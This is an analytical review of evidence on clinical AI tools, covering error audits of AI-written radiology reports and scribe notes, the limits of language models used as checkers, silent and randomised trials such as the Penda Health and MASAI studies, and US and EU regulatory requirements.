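The 1.4% row and the two lower specificities roughly match a real test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, ran OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 reports from a public database that hospital staff had not marked as wrong. With a single prompt, o3 flagged 191 reports, and reviewers agreed with 12 of the flags (6%). An improved version flagged 88, of which 14 were right (16%). At a minute per flag, a reviewer would spend about 16 minutes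 for each real error with the first version and 6 with the improved one.

The rarity of errors, to which Kim and colleagues attribute the false alarms, explains only part of them. Kim's single prompt wrongly flagged about 18% of clean reports, while Qwen3 wrongly flagged about 0.5% in Kunming. At the error rate in Kim's study, a checker with Qwen3's specificity would be right in about three of every four flags. The two teams also counted false alarms differently. Kim's reviewers included typing errors, which the Kunming team counted as real errors, and anything the reviewers would have needed the image to confirm.

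Shen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real emergency reports. It flagged 207, and 117 of the flags (57%) were right. The other 90 were wrong, so it flagged at least 13% of the clean reports, a rate not much better than that of Kim's single prompt. Its flags were nine times as likely to be right as that prompt's, mainly because at least 15% of the emergency reports had errors, about ten times the share in Kim's sample.

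### Audits of AI-written reports

All of those reports came from people. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) audited a model's output. They used gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to sort the contents of 2.1 million German free-text reports into standard forms. Five residents corrected 920 of these forms field by field against the original reports and marked anything the originals didn't support.

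The residents found hallucinations in 5 of 513 X-ray forms (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT forms (1.5%). These rates are low, but the task was easy because the model only had to move existing text into the right boxes. If the same rates held across the whole archive, roughly 20,000 X-ray and CT reports would still contain invented content. This estimate is crude because the residents checked only forms for which the model had chosen a suitable template.

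Incomplete copying was far more common. A radiologist examined the 100 forms that differed most from their corrected versions and classed the main error as missing text in 63 and as hallucination in 4. Puttkammer and colleagues consider omissions the more manageable problem because a missing statement leaves a field that is empty or marked "not mentioned". This seems too optimistic, because the same mark appears when the radiologist didn't mention something, and a reader has to open the original report to tell the two cases apart.

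They also suggest using a similarity score to choose which forms a person should review, because all 11 hallucinations were in the lowest-scoring 30%. But that score compared each form with its corrected version, which exists only after a person has reviewed the form. A score that compares the form with the original report might work as well, but they didn't test one. Even then, people would have to review more than 600,000 reports to cover 30% of the archive.

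### Audits of AI-written visit notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used one for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of their own drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the checked drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. The physicians rated 19 drafts (5.3%) as having an error that could do serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft incorrectly listed starting aspirin for ankle pain as part of the patient's plan.

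In this audit, each note had one annotator and there was no adjudication. Physicians relied on their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form. They probably noticed a wrong treatment plan more reliably than an error about a symptom the patient had mentioned once.

The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had changed nothing in 14.9% of them. The error ratings cover a different set of notes, so it is unknown how many of the unedited ones contained mistakes.

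In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. One scribe documented a physical examination, including a description of a rash, for a telephone call in which the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Both entries look routine, and only the transcript shows that they are unsupported.

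Language models did nearly all the searching. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of these with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The remaining 618 findings were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which they often would have in a hospital. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the rate is 24.8%.

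### How the reviewer's standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues reran the review on about a fifth of the notes, replacing the strict instruction with a lenient one. Given the same notes and candidate errors, the same model upheld 79.0% of the candidates, up from 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

Clinicians couldn't settle which standard was right. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician reviewed a mix of findings that the models had upheld and candidates they had rejected, without knowing which was which. They judged 32 of the 33 upheld findings and all 13 rejected candidates to be genuine errors. The strict standard may discard many real errors, at least among those the models rated as important. Fox and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that clinicians tend to agree with whatever an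 auditor shows them. Adding deliberately false findings to the mix would show which explanation is right.

Human and automated reviewers can also find errors at very different rates in the same notes. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study of 385 consultations in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%.

The unit of counting matters almost as much. *Beyond human ears*, a review of AI scribes, says that published hallucination rates of around 1–3% depend heavily on how researchers define a hallucination. In one large annotation project, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If each note had 30 sentences and the errors were independent, about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853³⁰). *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical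 conversations* reports errors in 2% of 2,160 data points from simulated medication histories. That figure isn't comparable with Fox's 31.3%, which is a percentage of notes.

### A second model as checker

Many developers now have a second language model check the first one's output, which works fairly well for removing false alarms. Most of the improvement in Kim's study came from using two prompts, one for o3 to list possible errors and another for it to re-examine each one. However, the second step can't catch errors in reports that the first step didn't flag, because it never receives them.

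Adding a model from another company made little difference in Fox and colleagues' audit. On the sampled notes, Opus 5 alone found errors in 27.8% and GPT-5.5 alone in 54.8%. Combining them, with the tiebreak, added only one percentage point to Opus 5's figure, so Opus 5, the stricter model, effectively determined the count.

To test what checkers miss, the same team built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and had models score both notes in each pair (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, in the companion paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, depending on how the researchers set up the checker, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

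Rewording the instructions or having the model vote several times didn't solve this. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If 18% of notes have an omission, as at Davis, about 57% of its flags would be right. Real performance could differ, because the cut-offs that worked on the test notes didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

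These results are the best evidence here that models share errors. Nearly every checker Fox and colleagues tried performed close to chance at detecting omissions, so a panel of models could unanimously approve a note that leaves out a drug allergy. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. A human reviewer may therefore catch omissions that a second or third model would miss.

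It is less clear whether a model is more lenient when checking its own text. In the scribe audit, Opus 5 rejected roughly nine in ten of the candidate errors it had proposed, so it didn't favor its own claims. But it had been instructed to reject them, and as far as anyone outside the vendors knows, it hadn't written the notes. A direct test would have several models write notes from the same transcripts, then check their own notes and one another's.

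### Checking against the record or the image

A checker that has the source can catch errors that seem plausible from the text alone. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-written summaries of hospital stays in which a model with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements. This is encouraging, but when most statements are true, simple agreement can make a checker look better than it is. If 90% of the statements were true, a checker that approved everything would score 90%.

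Audit results also depend on the source used to check the notes. Researchers often compare AI notes with notes that clinicians wrote about the same consultations. Fox and colleagues audited 98 such clinician notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every one, most often a missing fact. Some of those omissions were surely deliberate, since a good note is shorter than the conversation. Still, if an AI note correctly includes a fact the clinician left out, that fact would look like a hallucination when checked against the clinician's note.

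A transcript can also be wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated consultations in which a human interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe copied 11 of them into its note and the other copied 12. Ten of the errors were in interpreting the patient's speech, and one scribe copied 8 of these while the other copied all 10. For the 10 errors in interpreting the clinician's speech, the two scribes together copied only 5 out of a possible 20. A checker that relied on the interpreter's version of the patient's words would conclude that the notes were accurate.

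The strongest source for checking a radiology report is the image. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes ATARI, a system that looks for reports that name the wrong side of the body. Its accuracy was 97.4% with the text alone and 98.3% when it could also query the image, a gain of about eight reports in 898. This small gain may understate the image's value, because an older text-based tool had already flagged all 898 reports based on their wording. To measure what the image adds, researchers would need reports that name the wrong side throughout, since text-only tools cannot detect that error.

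## Trials in clinics and the evidence regulators require

An error audit can show that a document is wrong, but not whether the mistake changed anyone's treatment. It also misses errors that arise only in use, such as when a hospital's software saves images in an unfamiliar format or a person tells a chatbot only some of their symptoms. To find those errors, researchers have to run the system on live cases, first without anyone acting on its output and then with clinicians or patients using it.

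### A silent trial, step by step

A team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys would need surgery. Before going live, the team set the model's alarm threshold to catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing an obstruction does the most harm. On live cases, the model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

From August to December 2020, doctors treated their patients as usual while separate researchers ran the new ultrasounds through the model and recorded its predictions. The researchers later compared the predictions with the doctors' decisions about which children to operate on. Hiding the predictions from the surgeons mattered because surgery was the reference standard. If the surgeons had seen them, a false alarm could have led to an operation and then been counted as a correct prediction.

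The model flagged all 523 live kidneys as obstructed, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The team first suspected that the new patients' ages and the side of the obstructed kidney had caused the errors. *The silent trial* reports that adjusting for both raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84, even without information about age or side, so file format explains nearly all of the drop.

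The recovery was less complete than the AUC suggests. On a second set of 711 live kidneys, the retrained model's AUC was 0.91, but its specificity was 54%, compared with 69% in the original test. It would have flagged about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys in the set and about 293 healthy ones, so only about one flag in five would have been right.

Other silent trials have found smaller drops. *DEPLOYR* describes 12 models for predicting laboratory results, most of which scored several percentage points lower on live patients. One possible reason is that some data in the stored records weren't available when the model had to make its prediction. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Over three months in 2025, it processed 884 new notes and did worse than on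 old ones. Its severity grades matched human review in 62% of the notes.

A silent trial can show that a model fails on local data, but not whether a clinician would notice the failure. For written output, someone still has to decide what the correct text would have been, so the problems of expert grading remain.

### The Oxford study of chatbots and the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people without medical training use a model that performs well on its own. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

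The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

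| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one while chatting with a user | Relevant conditions in the user's final answer (95% interval for the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| No chatbot | | | 0.55–0.67 |

In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important details in their first message, and only seven of those added more symptoms later. When the model suggested the right condition, users often didn't adopt it. About 34% of the conditions that models suggested were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final answers, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

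Some of the model's advice was also plausible but wrong. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, which is reasonable for a migraine.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a long list had more chances to be counted correct. The level of care is a fairer comparison because models and users both had to choose one of five options. On that measure, the gap was at least 12 percentage points on average, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

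Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and some scores above 80% corresponded to user scores below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

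Nobody in the study was ill, so it could detect misunderstandings but not any injuries they might cause. A person in pain might describe symptoms more fully than someone reading from a card, or might panic and leave more out. All three models are also now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on benchmarks, but they don't know whether users would benefit.

### The Penda Health study in Nairobi

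Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Kenya, tested a tool called AI Consult on real patients. The tool uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction in 15 clinics, where Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. The abstract gives the total as 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked at Penda.

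OpenAI also selected the 108 physicians who judged the errors. They read the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 49% of visits with it, so either care at these clinics was often poor or the raters were strict.

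The raters also disagreed often. Kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, and for treatment, two physicians reading the same record disagreed nearly four times in ten about whether it contained an error. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it can't easily explain the result, but a bias shared by the raters could. The tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes (by the end, a median of about 600 characters, compared with 490), and a fuller note may make the same care look better. Raters who see only the record also can't detect a symptom that the clinician never asked about.

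The live rollout exposed a fault that earlier testing had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its responses arrived too late to be useful. In the first month, clinicians who could see red alerts left almost as many unresolved as those who couldn't. After engineers sped up the system and managers coached the staff, the share of visits in the AI group that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

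Patients reported no clear benefit. Only about 39% answered the follow-up call eight days after the visit. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether patients seek care elsewhere may also be a poor guide to prescribing errors, because those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3%).

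A second trial of the tool measured outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and again assigned clinicians at random. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls, while another supplied 90 AI patients and 585 controls.

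Experts again preferred the AI group's records. The odds that they rated the diagnosis or the treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high for that group. Perhaps care improved but too few patients had a bad outcome for the trial to show it, or perhaps the notes improved more than the care did.

### When the judge has examined the patient

A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, helps separate these explanations. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, had community health workers examine patients and write a care plan, then revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians rated a subset from the written notes alone.

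The academic physicians preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not detect more disease.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, so they were taking the feedback seriously. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The result shows that a model can improve the written record enough to satisfy expert reviewers without improving the decisions in it. It doesn't refute the Nairobi study, because the workers in Kano had less training than Penda's clinicians and used a different tool.

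Experts in the Nairobi trial also reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. The review did not include green signals, so it could catch bad advice but not false reassurance. Omissions did occur in the earlier study, including one case in which a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy and the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative.

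### MASAI and the cancers that screening missed

In breast screening, follow-up can reveal missed cancers without relying on an expert's opinion. An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the woman's next screening is due, or within two years if that screening was her last. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities funded the trial.

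Transpara, a commercial AI product, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's assessment. This arrangement cut their reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

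The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but did not show that it was better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

AI-supported screening found cancer in roughly 75 more women, but only about 11 fewer women had interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 75. Many of the extra cancers must therefore have been slower-growing. Finding those early may spare a woman harsher treatment later, or it may lead to treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed her. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were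 small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But harmless tumours would also be expected to be small and not to have spread. Results from later screening rounds would help to settle whether the benefit is real.

Interval cancers reveal what both the AI and the radiologists missed. But the overall rate doesn't show who was responsible for each miss, and it leaves out cancers that cause no symptoms before the next screening.

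The trial also tested only one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, about the same as version 1.7. Under MASAI's rules, only one reader would have examined the mammograms for the other interval cancers.

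### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

Few products have evidence like MASAI's when they go on sale, and US rules often don't require it. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A test on stored images may be enough for clearance. Makers of new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, which normally involves clinical trials.

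Some software avoids all three routes. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies a 2016 law that excludes certain tools for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. Software that analyses a medical image cannot be excluded, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. Other tools may be excluded if they use patient data and trusted medical references, support the clinician's decision without directing it, and show the clinician the reasons for a recommendation. Software that advises patients directly is generally a device, according to a summary by CITI Program, a research training provider.

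Transpara needs FDA review because it reads images, while a tool like AI Consult, which reads notes and explains its alerts to a clinician, might not. This legal boundary is workable but has little to do with how easily a clinician can notice an error.

Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Experiments on automation bias give some reason for caution, because a single suggestion leaves the clinician with no alternative to compare it with. The day after the revision, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports.

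The guidance is only partly clear about generative AI. In one example, a documentation tool can avoid device rules if it doesn't analyse the underlying image and meets the other criteria. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has previously treated some documentation software as administrative, which would exempt it from those criteria, so a maker of AI scribes can't be sure which approach applies to its product.

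### The European Union's dates

EU device law already requires clinical evidence for medical devices. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

A table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the new compliance deadlines. Standalone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have until 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

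Besides a delay, the industry body MedTech Europe wanted device makers to be able to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complains that industrial AI won an exemption while medical devices did not. Device makers may still get something close to what it wanted, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

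### Trials first or monitored use

People who favour early use argue that waiting also harms patients. In the Nairobi study, AI Consult ran in the control group with its alerts hidden from clinicians. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool had raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinician credited the tool with catching a child's heart defect. She said that on any other day she would have sent the child home.

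These cases are moving but weak evidence. About 40% of visits in the control group ended with a hidden red alert, so some alerts would precede bad outcomes by chance. The alerts in the fatal case did concern the right organs, however. An infant in the AI group also died after red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

The trials allow a rough estimate of the effects of delaying deployment. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. At that rate, using the tool for a year would prevent about 2,000 failures that a delay would allow, but the true effect could be anywhere from 5,200 prevented to 400 caused. For a programme that screens a million women, MASAI's results imply about 1,400 more cancers found with AI, and between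 roughly 620 fewer and 320 more interval cancers. Screening programmes are also short of radiologists, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes, so the saving in reading time is valuable too.

Trials are also slow. Counting interval cancers takes at least two years, and the maker may have replaced the software by then. If regulators required a trial like MASAI for every new version, hospitals would always be using old ones.

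The case for requiring trials before deployment depends on how well monitoring would detect harm. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten-week study, about one for every 3,300 visits, while the physician raters found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits they reviewed. Even if the raters were ten times too strict, nearly all the errors went unreported. Because staff can report only the errors they notice, monitored use is safe only if someone also checks a random sample of cases against the patient, a laboratory test or later outcomes.

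Hospitals can sometimes start using a tool while they test it. Penda gave its tool, AI Consult, to a random half of its clinicians, so some patients could benefit immediately while the rest served as a comparison group. This works best for software that checks a clinician's own plan. If AI Consult misses an error, the plan is no worse than it would have been without the tool, unless a green signal discourages the clinician from rechecking it. Software that drafts radiology reports needs stronger evidence before anyone relies on it, because a draft that leaves out a tumour replaces the report the radiologist would have written.

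No hospital controls who uses a chatbot that advises the public, or follows up afterwards. Bean and colleagues recommend testing these chatbots with real users before release. This needn't cause a long delay, since they collected the data for their own study in less than eight weeks. They paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all.
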